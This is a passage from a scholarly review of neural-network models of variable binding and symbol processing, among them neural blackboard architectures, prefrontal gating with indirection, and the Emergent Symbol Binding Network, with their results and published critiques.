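The more general objection to hybrid models is that they assume what a theory of symbols in neural networks should explain. A DUAL agent would pass Marcus's identity test trivially, because its processor can copy any symbol it receives, but this does not explain how neurons could do the same. Kokinov and Zareva-Toncheva themselves describe the agents as more complex than connectionist units.

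AMBR also creates a new agent for each hypothesis and links it to others while solving a problem. Brains do not seem able to grow new neurons and connections that quickly. A reasonable reply is that an agent could stand for a circuit of many neurons, and a new hypothesis could recruit an existing circuit. But this brings back the binding problem, because it requires an explanation of how one circuit stores a reference to another and changes that reference on demand.

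DUAL also lacks the distributed codes that Holyoak and Hummel require. They object that discrete symbols for "dog" and "cat" do not express what dogs and cats have in common. AMBR can identify milk and water as liquids only because its designers put both under that concept.

Learning is an even larger gap. The designers wrote AMBR's concepts, episodes and symbolic operations by hand, and Kokinov and Petrov explicitly set gradual learning aside. Petrov and Kokinov suggest that practice could raise a processor's efficiency, but this would only speed up operations it already has. Hypotheses vanish when they drop out of working memory. Hummel and Holyoak made a similar complaint about most models of analogy, which discard a mapping after working it out. A later project on AMBR, described in *Adaptive Problem Solving by Analogy*, aimed to address part of this gap by generalizing known solutions.

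DUAL therefore provides little evidence about whether neural networks need dedicated mechanisms to process symbols. It shows how useful graded activation can be for directing symbolic processing, but its design assumes a symbolic processor in every unit. If each unit corresponds to a circuit of neurons, that circuit might bind by synchrony or multiplication, or it might be a conventional network that has learned to bind.

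## Neural blackboards: gated circuits for sentence structure

DUAL does not explain how one circuit of neurons could store a reference to another and change it on demand. Van der Velde and de Kamps, in *Neural blackboard architectures of combinatorial structures in cognition* (2006), proposed a circuit that could do this. They designed it for sentences, after simple recurrent networks had failed their tests on new combinations of familiar words.

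In artificial intelligence, a blackboard is a shared workspace where specialised programs post and read symbols. A program can copy the symbol for "cat" onto it as often as necessary. Van der Velde and de Kamps think a brain can't do the same, because the neurons for "cat" get their meaning from their connections to perception, action and other concepts, and a copy elsewhere would lack those connections. They write in *Combinatorial structures and processing in Neural Blackboard Architectures* (2015) that concepts stay in place. In their model, a temporary path connects the words of a sentence.

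### A gate that stays open

A gating circuit controls whether activity can pass from one group of neurons, X, to another, Y. X excites a relay group, which excites Y. But X also excites an inhibitory group that silences the relay, so normally nothing gets through. A control signal opens the gate by exciting a second inhibitory group, which silences the first.

In the simulation, a group with total input $x$ settles at a firing rate of

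$$F(x)=\frac{500}{1+e^{-(x-5)}}$$

spikes per second. X excites the relay and the first inhibitory group with a weight of 0.2, and the inhibitory connections have a weight of 1. If X fires at 50 spikes per second and the control signal is 30, the equations give these rates:

| Group | Gate closed | Gate open |
|---|---|---|
| Second inhibitory group | 3 | 500 |
| First inhibitory group | 420 | 0 |
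| Relay to Y | 0 | 497 |

A memory circuit is a pair of gates, one in each direction, controlled by its own delay assembly, a group of neurons that keep one another active. The assembly switches on when X and Y are active together, and it holds the gates open after both have stopped being active. X and Y stay bound until the delay activity fades. Experiments on working memory have found neurons that keep firing in this way, but the simulation did not model how they do it and instead used a time constant of ten seconds for the activity.

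### Building "cat chases mouse"

Words connect to one another through noun-phrase and verb-phrase assemblies, which van der Velde and de Kamps call structure assemblies. Each noun has a memory circuit to every noun-phrase assembly (N1, N2 and so on), and each verb has one to every verb-phrase assembly (V1, V2 and so on). Within each structure assembly, gates separate a main part from several subassemblies, including one for the agent, who acts, and one for the theme, which is acted on. A grid of memory circuits joins every noun-phrase agent subassembly to every verb-phrase agent subassembly, and a second grid does the same for themes.

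The sentence then forms as follows:

1. "Cat" activates its word assembly, and a free noun-phrase assembly, say N1, becomes active. Because both are active at once, the memory circuit between them switches on.
2. "Chases" binds to V1 in the same way.
3. A control circuit detects a noun followed by a verb and opens the agent gates of all structure assemblies. Only N1 and V1 are active, so only their agent subassemblies respond. The memory circuit where they cross in the grid switches on and inhibits the others in its row and column.
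4. "Mouse" activates a new assembly, N2, and binds to it, while N1 falls silent.
5. The control circuit opens the theme gates, which binds N2 to V1 as the theme.

The resulting path runs from "cat" through N1, V1 and N2 to "mouse", with "chases" attached to V1. Without the gates between main parts and subassemblies, the path would only associate the three words with one another, and "mouse chases cat" would produce the same association.

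### What does the cat chase?

Van der Velde and de Kamps simulated the answer to this question with three sentences stored at once: "cat chases mouse", "mouse chases cat" and "cat bites dog". The network had 641 groups of neurons. The words in the question activate every structure assembly bound to "cat" or "chases". The agent gates then open, and the verb-phrase assemblies compete:

| Assembly | Sentence | Input from "chases" | Input from "cat" as agent |
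|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Cat chases mouse | Yes | Yes |
| V2 | Mouse chases cat | Yes | No |
| V3 | Cat bites dog | No | Yes |

V1 gets the most input and wins. The network silences the words and the noun-phrase assemblies and opens the theme gates, so activity flows from V1 to N2 and on to "mouse". A chain of 15 neurons, each active for 25 milliseconds, controls the order of these steps. The same chain would work for any question of this form.

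"Who chases the cat?" activates the same two words but opens the theme gates first. V2 now wins, and the agent gates lead to "mouse" by a different path. The delay assemblies keep firing, so the network can answer further questions about the same sentences.

### Jackendoff's four challenges

The linguist Ray Jackendoff set out four problems for neural theories of language in his 2002 book *Foundations of Language*. The first is how many bindings a sentence can require at once. In "the cat that the dog bites chases the mouse", the cat is the theme of "bites" and the agent of "chases". The blackboard handles such sentences with more kinds of structure assembly, for clauses, adjectives and so on, and with an extra theme subassembly that lets a noun bind to a verb inside a clause.

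This also suggests why some sentences are hard. In "the cat that the dog that the boy likes bites chases the mouse", "cat" and "dog" both still have to be bound as the theme of a verb when "likes" arrives, so the wrong one may bind. In "the fact that the mouse that the cat chases roars surprises the boy", nouns and verbs come in the same order but only "mouse" still has to be bound as a theme, and people find this sentence much easier. In a commentary published with the article, Carol Whitney objected that some sentences without this ambiguity are just as hard as the first.

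In another commentary, Colin Phillips and Matthew Wagers argued that the blackboard binds words to words but has no unit for a whole phrase. It would therefore have trouble with "Bill finished his homework on Tuesday and Sally did so too", where "did so" stands for a phrase. They thought a delay assembly might also serve as that unit.

Jackendoff's second challenge, the "problem of 2", concerns items that occur twice, as in "the little star is beside a big star". If both occurrences activate the same neurons, the network may represent one star that is both little and big. Separate neurons for each occurrence would avoid this, but then what a person learned about one star would not apply to the other. In the blackboard, the single word assembly for "star" binds to two noun-phrase assemblies, one bound to "little" and the other to "big". Sabinasz, Richter and Schöner (2023), in *Neural dynamic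 foundations of a theory of higher cognition*, solve the same problem in a model that finds described objects in a visual scene. They bind the parts of a description through a shared index, which lets the model distinguish a small tree from a large one.

Variables are the third challenge. Suppose the network has stored "John gives Mary a book" and "Mary gives John a pen", and is asked what Mary owns. Van der Velde and de Kamps propose a control network that moves from a state for the agent of owning to an associated state for the recipient of giving. The control network then opens the recipient gates, which selects the first sentence, in which Mary is the recipient. Opening the theme gates then leads to the book. The association between the two states does not involve Mary, so it would work for anyone.

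Lokendra Shastri, the co-designer of SHRUTI, objected that the blackboard uses the same agent and recipient subassemblies for all verbs. It has no unit specific to owners, so a rule about owners has nothing to connect to. He gave SHRUTI an A on this challenge and the blackboard a D. The D is harsh, but this is the least developed of the four solutions, because the simulation did not include the control network that would apply the rule.

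The last challenge is to turn a brief pattern of activity into a lasting memory after one exposure, as when someone agrees to meet for lunch and later turns up. The hippocampus can quickly link whatever is active within about a second. If the words alone were active, it would store "cat chases mouse" and "mouse chases cat" identically. But the delay assemblies specify the whole structure, and they can stay active together for the seconds that synapses need to change. The hippocampus could later reactivate them to restore the sentence.

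Shastri doubted that the hippocampus could link that many assemblies. He estimated a limit of about seven, while even a moderately complex sentence needs more than ten. Whitney found another difficulty. A remembered sentence must return to the assemblies it originally used, which may be busy. With 100 noun-phrase assemblies and four nouns in each of two sentences, the chance of a clash is

$$1-\frac{96\times95\times94\times93}{100\times99\times98\times97}\approx 15\%$$

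### The argument from connection paths

In a 2013 review, Jerome Feldman argued that only labels such as synchrony could explain how people bind new items. In his example, a listener who is told that Feldman's granddaughter Sonnet is brilliant can immediately say who is brilliant, although no connections for this fact existed beforehand. Van der Velde and de Kamps replied in *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding* (2015) that every model of binding depends on existing connections.

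They argue that activity must travel along some path from the sensory neurons activated by hearing the sentence to the motor neurons activated in answering the question. A binding can affect the answer only if it changes what happens on that path. Synchrony between two nodes therefore cannot affect the answer unless another circuit receives signals from both and responds to their timing.

They compare a researcher who observes synchrony to a passer-by who sees three lit windows in an office building at night. The passer-by can tell at once which rooms are in use, but a person in one of the rooms can't tell without contacting the others. Inside the brain, the arrival time of signals is what matters. Signals from two nodes that fire together may arrive at different times if one path is longer, and signals from two nodes that fire at different times may arrive together.

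Van der Velde and de Kamps apply this to SHRUTI. They take its synchrony detectors to be the circuits for stored facts, each of which responds to one complete proposition. SHRUTI could not have such a circuit for "John gives Sonnet a book" if Sonnet is new, so they conclude that it cannot handle this fact. They make a similar point about LISA and DORA, which have units for whole propositions.

Shastri had already answered this criticism in 2006. SHRUTI needs fact circuits only for facts in long-term memory, not for applying its rules to new facts. It does need a node for Sonnet, as the 2015 article points out, and the model includes no explanation of where that node comes from.

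The general argument is sound, but it shows only that synchrony also needs circuits. To answer "Sonnet" when asked who owns the book, a brain would need a circuit that detects which person's node fires together with "owner". Such a circuit need not be specific to a proposition. For example, each person's node could have one output gate that opens when the node's pulses coincide with those of the role being asked about. Shadlen and Movshon raised a separate doubt about whether neurons can detect coincidences precisely enough. Van der Velde and de Kamps themselves allow that synchrony could help select among existing paths, though they knew of no model that used it this way for new bindings.

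They argue that a brain can have enough paths without connecting everything to everything. Few pairs of airports have a direct flight, but travellers can get between almost any two by changing a few times at hubs. Networks with this property are called small-world networks, and structure assemblies act as their hubs in the brain. For a new name like Sonnet, a second blackboard would bind familiar speech sounds into a temporary word, which could then bind to a noun-phrase assembly.

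Doumas, Holyoak and Hummel had made nearly the opposite objection in 2006. They argued that the blackboard stores bindings in its connections, but later neurons receive only activity, and the same assemblies are active for "cat chases mouse" as for "mouse chases cat". In their reply, *From neural dynamics to true combinatorial structures*, van der Velde and de Kamps answered that comprehension happens over time and does not require later neurons to have an explicit copy of the structure. The simulation supports their answer for single questions. It is less clear how the blackboard would compare two whole situations, as LISA does when it finds an analogy.

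### Counting the circuits

Hadley calculated that 5,000 nouns and 3,000 verbs would need 15 million memory circuits for the agent role alone, and over 60 million in all. The reply points out that he had connected nouns directly to verbs. The structure assemblies in between reduce the number greatly, because a person needs only about 100 of each kind to hold the sentences currently in mind:

| Memory circuits | Calculation | Number |
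|---|---|---|
| Nouns to verbs, Hadley's reading | 5,000 × 3,000 | 15,000,000 |
| Nouns to noun-phrase assemblies | 5,000 × 100 | 500,000 |
| Verbs to verb-phrase assemblies | 3,000 × 100 | 300,000 |
| Noun-phrase to verb-phrase agents | 100 × 100 | 10,000 |

Van der Velde and de Kamps are right about this, but the number of circuits still grows with vocabulary. They put the vocabulary of an average 17-year-old at more than 60,000 words, which would require about six million circuits. The blackboard for speech sounds would also reduce this number, because words would connect to the structure assemblies through about 100 temporary word assemblies.

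Every additional role needs another grid, and Whitney noted that using 1,000 assemblies of each kind to reduce clashes would increase each grid to a million circuits. Ross Gayler pointed out that holographic vectors avoid this growth in circuitry but are subject to interference.

### Who builds and controls the blackboard?

Hadley's more serious worry was how millions of correctly wired circuits could arise. Genes could not specify all of them, because some kinds of subassembly exist only in some languages. He thought it very unlikely that ordinary learning could shape so many identical circuits out of unstructured connections. He found it most plausible that the grids are innate and experience determines what each one is for. He also suggested replacing each memory circuit with a simpler neuron that responds to a conjunction and stays active for a while.

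Shastri pointed out another problem, similar to those Marcus raised. If N1 and V1 learn that a singular noun takes a singular verb, N2 and V2 do not learn it. Shastri admitted that SHRUTI has the same problem with its copies of predicates. The blackboard thus keeps a single representation of each word but not of each grammatical rule.

Van der Velde and de Kamps accept that their architecture might not develop from simple learning in an unstructured network. They argue that this doesn't make it wrong, because the visual cortex already has cells tuned to particular line orientations at birth. This is a fair reply to the demand that networks learn everything, but it doesn't show that the language circuits are innate.

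The blackboard architecture also lacks a full account of control. Rens Bod and two colleagues argued that the hard part of understanding a sentence is deciding who is the agent, and that the blackboard leaves this to an unexplained preprocessor. "The fact that the boy comprehends surprises the teacher" can mean that the teacher is surprised by a fact the boy comprehends, or by the boy's comprehension. Van der Velde and de Kamps replied that people interpret sentences word by word and often miss ambiguities. That is true, but it does not explain how the control circuit picks a reading. They had sketched such a circuit for only one sentence, and had designed it by hand.

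Later work tried to connect the blackboard with learning. *Linking neural and symbolic representation and processing of conceptual structures* (van der Velde, Forth and colleagues, 2017) compares the blackboard with IDyOT, a more abstract system that derives sentence-like structures from statistical regularities in a collection of examples.

### Evidence from the brain

The 2006 article proposed converting the model's activity into predicted brain signals and comparing these with recordings. The 2015 article cited a brain-imaging study by Christophe Pallier and colleagues, who compared sentences made of real words with sentences made of meaningless ones. Some brain areas responded to content, while others responded to structure whether or not the words had meaning. This result fits a division between word assemblies and a blackboard, but it also fits almost any theory that separates vocabulary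 from grammar.

In a more direct experiment in 2014, Jane Wang and colleagues used magnetic stimulation to strengthen the connection between the hippocampus and part of the parietal cortex. People became better at remembering arbitrary pairs of faces and words, and the effect lasted up to 24 hours. The result supports the view that existing paths carry new associations, but it doesn't show that they carry sentence structure, because a face paired with a word has no roles such as agent or theme.

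Ralph-Axel Müller saw evidence against specialised grammatical circuits in the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region important for language. The same part of this region becomes more active when a sentence is ungrammatical and when it doesn't make sense, which suggests that grammar and meaning share circuits. He granted that separate circuits might be too small for brain imaging to distinguish. That would apply to the blackboard's gates, which are at the scale of small groups of neurons.

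## Addressable memory: a prefrontal gating model and the Emergent Symbol Binding Network

The neural blackboard binds a word to a role by holding open a path between them. Computer programs usually bind by storing an item in one memory location and writing that location's address wherever they need the item. The stored address is a pointer, and using one memory location to refer to another is called indirection.

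Suppose location 3 contains "steak" and the patient role contains the number 3. To find the patient, the program reads the 3 and then looks in location 3. The role holds only the location's number, so the same steps work for any word that location 3 can hold.

### A gated memory in the prefrontal cortex

*Indirection and symbol-like processing in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia* (Kriete, Noelle and colleagues, 2013) models how a brain might implement addressable memory. The prefrontal cortex keeps information active while a person works with it. In monkeys, it contains stripe-like patches of neurons, with dense connections inside each stripe and sparse ones between stripes. The stripes connect to separate regions of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and these regions connect back to the cortex.

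In the model, the basal ganglia act as gates. An input gate determines whether a stripe takes in new information or keeps what it has, and an output gate determines whether the stripe's contents can influence the rest of the network.

The model has 15 stripes for words and nine for roles, three each for agent, verb and patient. A word stripe stores a word as a pattern over 25 units, while a role stripe stores the address of a word stripe. At each step the network receives a word, its role and an instruction to store or recall. The table follows "Bob ate steak", simplified to one stripe per item:

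| Input | Word stripes | Role stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Store: Bob, agent | Stripe 1 takes in "Bob" | Agent takes in address 1 |
| Store: ate, verb | Stripe 2 takes in "ate" | Verb takes in address 2 |
| Store: steak, patient | Stripe 3 takes in "steak" | Patient takes in address 3 |
| Recall: patient | Stripe 3 releases "steak" | Patient releases address 3 |

In the last step, the instruction to recall the patient opens the output gate of the patient stripe. The address held there then opens the output gate of stripe 3, which sends "steak" to the response units.

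### Training the gates by reward

The designers do not fix when the gates open. The network learns this by trial and error from a simulated dopamine signal, which at the time of a reward is

$$\delta = r - \hat r$$

where $r$ is the reward received and $\hat r$ the reward expected. A correct answer gives a reward of 1 and an error gives 0. If the network expects 0.8 and answers correctly, $\delta$ is 0.2, which makes it more likely to use its gates in the same way again. If it answers wrongly, $\delta$ is −0.8, which makes it less likely to do so. For moments without a reward, the model compares a prediction that learns quickly with one that learns fifty times more slowly, so a cue that has recently come to predict reward can also train the gates.

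Some of the network's connections are fixed rather than learned (Kriete, 2013, supporting information). One set signals to each role stripe which word stripe has just taken in a word, and another runs from each address to the matching output gate. The network therefore learns when to store and release an address, but its designers determine what the address refers to. Kriete and colleagues think richer experience might produce these connections too, but they did not test this.

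### Words in roles they had never filled

The task used ten words, any of which could fill any of the three roles, which gives 1,000 possible sentences. Each network trained on 200 of them until it made no more than 5 percent errors. Kriete and colleagues then ran three tests, each with its own training set:

- In the standard test, the sentences were new, but every word had appeared in every role during training.
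- In the second test, the sentences combined words that had never occurred together, such as "knife" and "tire".
- In the hardest test, two of the ten words had never been the patient in training, and the test sentences used them as patients.

They compared the full model with two simpler versions and with a simple recurrent network:

| Network | New sentences | Words never seen together | Words in a new role |
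|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Stripes only | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Stripes with output gates | Good | Good | Poor |
| Stripes, output gates and addresses | Good | Good | Good |

The simpler versions show what each part contributes. With stripes only, all the stored words influence the response at once, so the network learns that "knife" and "tire" do not go together. Output gates prevent this by releasing one word at a time. But a stripe specialised in patients has still never learned to store "knife". Addresses solve this because the word stripe has already stored "knife" as an agent, and the patient stripe has already stored that word stripe's address when it held another word.

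Kriete and colleagues showed the accuracies in a bar chart without giving the numbers. Vankov and Bowers repeated the hardest test with an ordinary LSTM. It scored 30 percent, or 74 percent when it also had to output the sentence's structure, and they considered the higher score comparable to the full model's.

The researchers compared the three versions with stripes carefully, even choosing the number of word stripes that best suited the simplest version. The simple recurrent network is a weaker baseline. It learned the training sentences completely but could not generalize at all, and it was already an old design in 2013.

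### The limits of neural pointers

The model cannot point to a location it has never used, and a location can hold only words it has learned to represent. Unlike pointers in a computer, the model's pointers cannot be nested arbitrarily deep. Van der Velde and de Kamps's objection to copying words also applies, because each word stripe needs its own learned connections back to everything associated with the word it holds.

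O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues, in *How Limited Systematicity Emerges*, regard some of these limits as an advantage, because people are not fully systematic either. For example, people easily work out whose age to check in a bar but do much worse on the same logical problem in abstract terms. Mathematics and formal logic also take years of teaching. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that someone multiplying 42 by 17 might keep the partial products in separate stripes and use addresses to retrieve them for the final addition. They describe this as informed speculation.

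Human errors of this kind are a problem for the theory that the mind is a perfect symbol system. They do not specifically support pointers, because a network with any other imperfect binding method could also make them.

### New words and transformers

Miller, Naderi and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Is Not Enough*, gave newer networks the same three tests and added a fourth, with words that had never occurred in any training sentence. Most networks would have no trained representation for such a word, so Miller and colleagues split the work between two networks. An outer network learned to turn strings of five letters into vectors and back, and could do this for unfamiliar strings. An inner network then had to store and reproduce sentences of three such vectors.

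All the inner networks were trained on 200 sentences. Most combinations of inner and outer networks scored close to 100 percent on the first two tests. An inner LSTM with an outer LSTM scored below 65 percent on the other two, and its wrong answers tended to be familiar words that resembled the right one. An inner transformer with an outer transformer scored 100 percent on words in new roles but did poorly on entirely new words, although it got most of their letters right. An indirection model by Chaning Mullinax scored nearly 100 percent on all four tests. It stored each word vector in one of three memory stripes and learned from rewards when to open the gates.

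Attention was thus enough to pass the test that had distinguished Kriete's model from its rivals. The result for new words is less conclusive than the article's title suggests. The transformers were very small, and 200 sentences is very little training data for a transformer. The indirection model also moves vectors in and out of memory unchanged, so it does not have to learn how to copy a new one. A transformer has to learn this, and the experiment does not show whether it would with more examples.

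### Slots in the prefrontal cortex

The anatomy that inspired Kriete's model shows that the prefrontal cortex has separate stripes, but not what each one stores. In 2022 Yang Xie and colleagues recorded from thousands of prefrontal neurons while monkeys remembered a sequence of locations and then reproduced it. During the delay before the monkeys responded, the activity was roughly a sum of separate patterns, one for each position in the sequence. The code for the second location, for example, carried over to new sequences, as if each position had its own slot.

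These slots differ from Kriete's stripes in two ways. The same neurons contributed to several slots, so each slot was a separate direction in the population's activity, not a separate patch of cortex. Each slot also appeared to hold the location itself rather than a pointer to it, which resembles the model's simplest version more than the full one.

In 2025, James Whittington and colleagues proposed a theory of such "activity slots" in which the network can pass contents from one slot to another, so that the item it needs next arrives where the network reads it out. This would be an alternative to indirection, because the content moves and no address is necessary. The theory also makes the recordings weaker evidence for Kriete's model. Supporting that model would require evidence that activity in one prefrontal area specifies which other area to read.

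### A memory with two columns

Jonathan Cohen, who had worked on the prefrontal model, later helped to apply indirection to images. Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, present the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN). It has three parts:

- An encoder turns each image into a vector that describes it.
- A controller, which is an LSTM, carries out the task.
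- A memory has two columns. Each row contains a key, which the controller produces, and the description of the image that arrived at the same time.

The controller never receives the descriptions. When a new image arrives with description $\mathbf z$, the network compares it with every stored description $\mathbf v_i$ and returns a mixture of the corresponding keys $\mathbf k_i$:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\mathbf v_i\cdot\mathbf z}}{\sum_j e^{\mathbf v_j\cdot\mathbf z}},\qquad c_i=\sigma(\gamma\,\mathbf v_i\cdot\mathbf z+\beta),\qquad \mathbf k_{\text{read}}=g\sum_i w_i\,(\mathbf k_i\,\Vert\,c_i)$$

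The weights $w_i$ favour the closest match. The confidence $c_i$ scores each match from 0 to 1, using a sigmoid $\sigma$ with learned parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The symbol $\Vert$ means that the network appends this score to the key, and $g$ is a learned gate. The lookup has much the same form as attention, except that no learned weights transform the descriptions before the comparison, and the result contains no information about the image's appearance.

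Suppose the network views three images that follow either the pattern ABA or the pattern ABB. The controller receives:

| After image | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | Nothing |
| Second | Key 1, low confidence | Key 1, low confidence |
| Third | Key 1, high confidence | Key 2, high confidence |

The table would be the same for any two shapes that the encoder can tell apart. A controller that has learned the rule on one set of shapes can therefore apply it to another set. The second row also shows why the ESBN needs confidence values to learn to tell whether two images are the same. With only one item in memory, $w_1$ is always 1, so the network retrieves key 1 whether or not the images match.

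The controller learns what to write as keys. In one task, Webb and colleagues found that it wrote almost the same key for the first image whether the shapes were familiar or new, and likewise for the second and third. The keys seemed to stand for each image's position in the sequence. This is role-filler independence, and it results from keeping the two columns separate.

### Learning a rule from two shapes

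Webb and colleagues tested the network with 100 written characters, most of which they withheld from training. In the same/different task, networks judge whether two characters match. In the hardest version, they trained on only two characters, which allow four possible problems, and then had to judge the other 98.

The identity-rules task is a visual version of Marcus's experiment with infants. The first row of three characters follows the pattern ABA, ABB or AAA, and the network must choose one of four characters to complete a second row in the same pattern. In the relational matching task, the network must find the pair whose characters have the same relation to each other (same or different) as those in a given pair. In the distribution-of-three task, it must complete a row so that it contains the same three characters as the row above. In the hardest versions of these three tasks, the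 networks were trained on five characters and tested on the other 95.

The comparison networks included a transformer with a single layer, an LSTM, and a Neural Turing Machine, which is an LSTM with an external memory that does not separate keys from content. The Relation Net and PrediNet were designed for reasoning about relations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the hardest version of each task:

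| Network | Same/different | Relational matching | Distribution-of-three | Identity rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBN | 100.0 | 95.0 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| Transformer | 72.3 | 79.8 | 32.1 | 67.1 |
| Neural Turing Machine | 53.3 | 80.1 | 34.0 | 64.9 |
| LSTM | 54.8 | 60.7 | 34.8 | 62.5 |
| Relation Net | 66.8 | 79.6 | 26.5 | 41.4 |
| PrediNet | 68.5 | 68.4 | 27.8 | 59.9 |
| Chance | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

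The ESBN also learned within 100 to 200 training updates, while the others often needed thousands. An earlier article on the same network, *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning* (2020), similarly found that a Neural Turing Machine did only slightly better than an LSTM on untrained items. So an external memory is not enough to produce this result, and the separation of keys from content seems to matter.

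But the comparison networks failed mainly when they had very few characters to learn from. With 15 training characters instead of two or five, the transformer scored between 92 and 100 percent on all four tasks. Webb and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Catherine Chen and colleagues, in which a Neural Turing Machine generalized to new items after training on a dense enough sample of possible items. The two-column memory therefore greatly reduces the amount of training data a network needs, but networks without it may also be able to learn the rules.

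### The part played by normalization

Almost all the scores in the table depend on another addition, temporal context normalization. This rescales each feature of the descriptions across the images in a single problem to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.

With only two images, this normalization solves much of the same/different task. A feature that differs between the images takes equal and opposite values of a fixed size, whatever the size of the original difference, while a feature that is the same in both becomes zero in both. Two identical images therefore always produce the same result, whatever they show. This probably helps explain why the transformer scored 100 percent after training on only five characters, compared with 73.7 percent without normalization.

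The ESBN also needed normalization on the same/different task. Without it, accuracy stayed at chance even when no characters were withheld, though Webb and colleagues say that longer training or other settings might have helped. The identity-rules task is better evidence for the memory itself, because with 95 characters withheld and no normalization, the ESBN still scored 95.2 percent, compared with 38.6 percent for the transformer.

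In another test, fixed random connections replaced the encoder. The ESBN kept its high scores on all four tasks, but the transformer fell to 27.5 percent on the hardest identity-rules test. The transformer had apparently relied on the similarity between new characters and familiar ones. The ESBN needs only descriptions that are similar for the same image and different for different images.

The ESBN learns the content of its keys, and in that sense its symbols emerge without symbolic machinery, as Webb and colleagues say. But its memory is a dedicated mechanism, because the designers separated the memory's columns so that the network could bind variables. Webb and colleagues do not claim that training alone would produce such a mechanism. They conclude that a capacity for binding variables is essential for human-like abstraction and say that the ESBN has this capacity built in.

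### Designs with a bias towards relations

Graph networks build in less. A graph network represents objects as nodes and relations as links between them, and it applies one learned function to every link and another to every node. What it learns about one pair of objects is thus available for every other pair. The Relation Net is a simple case. For objects $o_1, o_2, \dots$ it computes

$$f\Big(\sum_{i,j} g(o_i,o_j)\Big)$$

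where $g$ and $f$ are small learned networks. Sharing $g$ between all pairs does not make it independent of what the objects look like, because $g$ receives their full descriptions and can respond wrongly to an unfamiliar one.

A structural bias can also be wrong for a task. The Relation Net compares two objects at a time, but distribution-of-three and identity rules depend on groups of three. With no characters withheld from training, it scored only 35.6 percent on distribution-of-three and 41.5 percent on identity rules. Ten times as many training examples raised these scores to 84.5 and 89.2 percent, so more data largely made up for the unsuitable design.

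The ESBN goes further by withholding the descriptions from the part of the network that learns the rule. Webb, Frankland and colleagues call this kind of restriction a relational bottleneck in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023). They review a family of models that use it and present the approach as a way to reconcile connectionist and symbolic theories. Awni Altabaa and colleagues have built the bottleneck into modules for transformers.

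*A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that restricting a network to relations between objects can lead it to represent the objects' relevant features separately, which makes those features easier to recombine.

### Separated objects and simple rules

The ESBN receives one character at a time, each in a separate image, so it never has to decide where one object ends and the next begins, which is much of the binding problem in vision. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that more complex scenes would require a visual attention mechanism to select objects one by one. They deliberately simplified the tasks to test generalization separately from other difficulties. This is a good reason for the design, but the results show only how a network can apply a rule to objects that have already been separated for it.

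The bottleneck may also exclude information the controller needs. Suppose the rule is that the second image must show something larger than the first. After the second image, the controller receives key 1 and a measure of how well the two images match. This measure is the same whichever image comes first, so the controller cannot distinguish small-then-large from large-then-small, as DORA learns to do. Webb and colleagues leave open whether such a strict separation limits the relations their network can learn, and suggest that a softer separation, encouraged during training, might be better.

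Miller and colleagues doubted that the tasks were hard enough. In their view, the ESBN's only clear advantage was that it needed fewer examples. They thought the transformer's success with more data might mean either that it can bind symbols or that the tasks do not require symbol binding.

Later models have made this doubt more pressing. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) gave the latest commercial vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, a test that resembles relational matching. The models had to choose a scene with the same relation over one with the same objects, and they reached the top of the scale. The article warns that such high scores cannot show whether the models grasped the relation or used a simpler strategy. When the relation was an equal number of objects, the same models scored below the top.

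In *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026), language models solved puzzles like the ones that inspired distribution-of-three almost perfectly when the rule related only a few elements, but their accuracy fell sharply when a rule required them to relate more elements at once. The number of elements they had to relate predicted their errors better than the length of the input or the total number of things in it. Some answers were invalid only because the input was too long for the model, not because its reasoning failed. The ESBN's tasks cannot test the difficulty of relating many elements, because none of their rules relates more than a few characters at a time.

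## Training conventional networks to represent structure

The ESBN can apply a rule to unfamiliar images because its designers built a memory that keeps keys and content separate. Another option is to leave a conventional network's architecture unchanged and change its training. If this works, it is the most direct evidence that symbol processing does not require a dedicated mechanism. Before anyone tried this approach, conventional networks had failed many tests, and researchers disagreed about what the failures meant.

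### Letters in new positions

Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut's 2006 model of short-term memory receives a list of letters and must repeat them in order. It has one input unit and one output unit for each letter. A layer of hidden units between them feeds back to itself, which keeps the list active after the input ends. No part of the model represents position separately. Over about a million training trials, it learns a conjunctive code, with different patterns for A in first position and A in second.

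This code helps explain why people recall a list better when its neighbouring letters often occur together. The model can learn, for example, that B in second position tends to follow A in first. Most competing models use the same unit for A in every position and bind it to a position only temporarily. Bowers, Damian and Davis (2009), in *A Fundamental Limitation of the Conjunctive Codes Learned in PDP Models*, grant that these competitors do not yet explain the effect of familiar sequences, but found Botvinick and Plaut's model too sensitive to such sequences. A modified version still failed in important respects.

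The two sides also disagreed about the model's failure when letters appeared in untrained positions. Botvinick and Plaut emphasised that over 99.9 percent of the lists in one test were new to the model. Bowers (2017), in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, replies that these lists still contained only familiar letters in familiar positions. He makes a similar criticism of a recurrent network that was claimed to capture what "cat" and "scat" have in common. It had not been tested on familiar words in new contexts, and a later test showed that it could not recognise them.

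Botvinick and Plaut replied that people would fail too. This is hard to check with letters, because every reader has seen every letter in every position. But when Bowers and his colleagues withheld A from first position, they still trained the model on other letters there. That evidence would suggest to a person that any letter can come first, but the model could not apply it to A. Botvinick and Plaut nevertheless concluded in *Postscript* that the criticism did little to challenge their model.

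Bowers also reports that the training task can change the code a network learns. Recurrent networks much like Botvinick and Plaut's learned distributed codes when they had to recall single items, but localist codes when they had to recall sequences. He and his colleagues attributed this to the superposition catastrophe, in which distributed patterns for several letters blend when they are active together.

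### New combinations of words

Van der Velde, van der Voort van der Kleij and de Kamps (2004), in *Lack of combinatorial productivity in language processing with simple recurrent networks*, tested an easier kind of generalization, in which every word stays in a familiar place in the sentence. They divided eight nouns and eight verbs into four groups. One group contained boy, girl, sees and hears, and another dog, cat, chases and kicks. Each training sentence used words from a single group, such as "boy sees girl" or "dog chases cat". The test sentences combined words from different groups, as in "dog sees cat".

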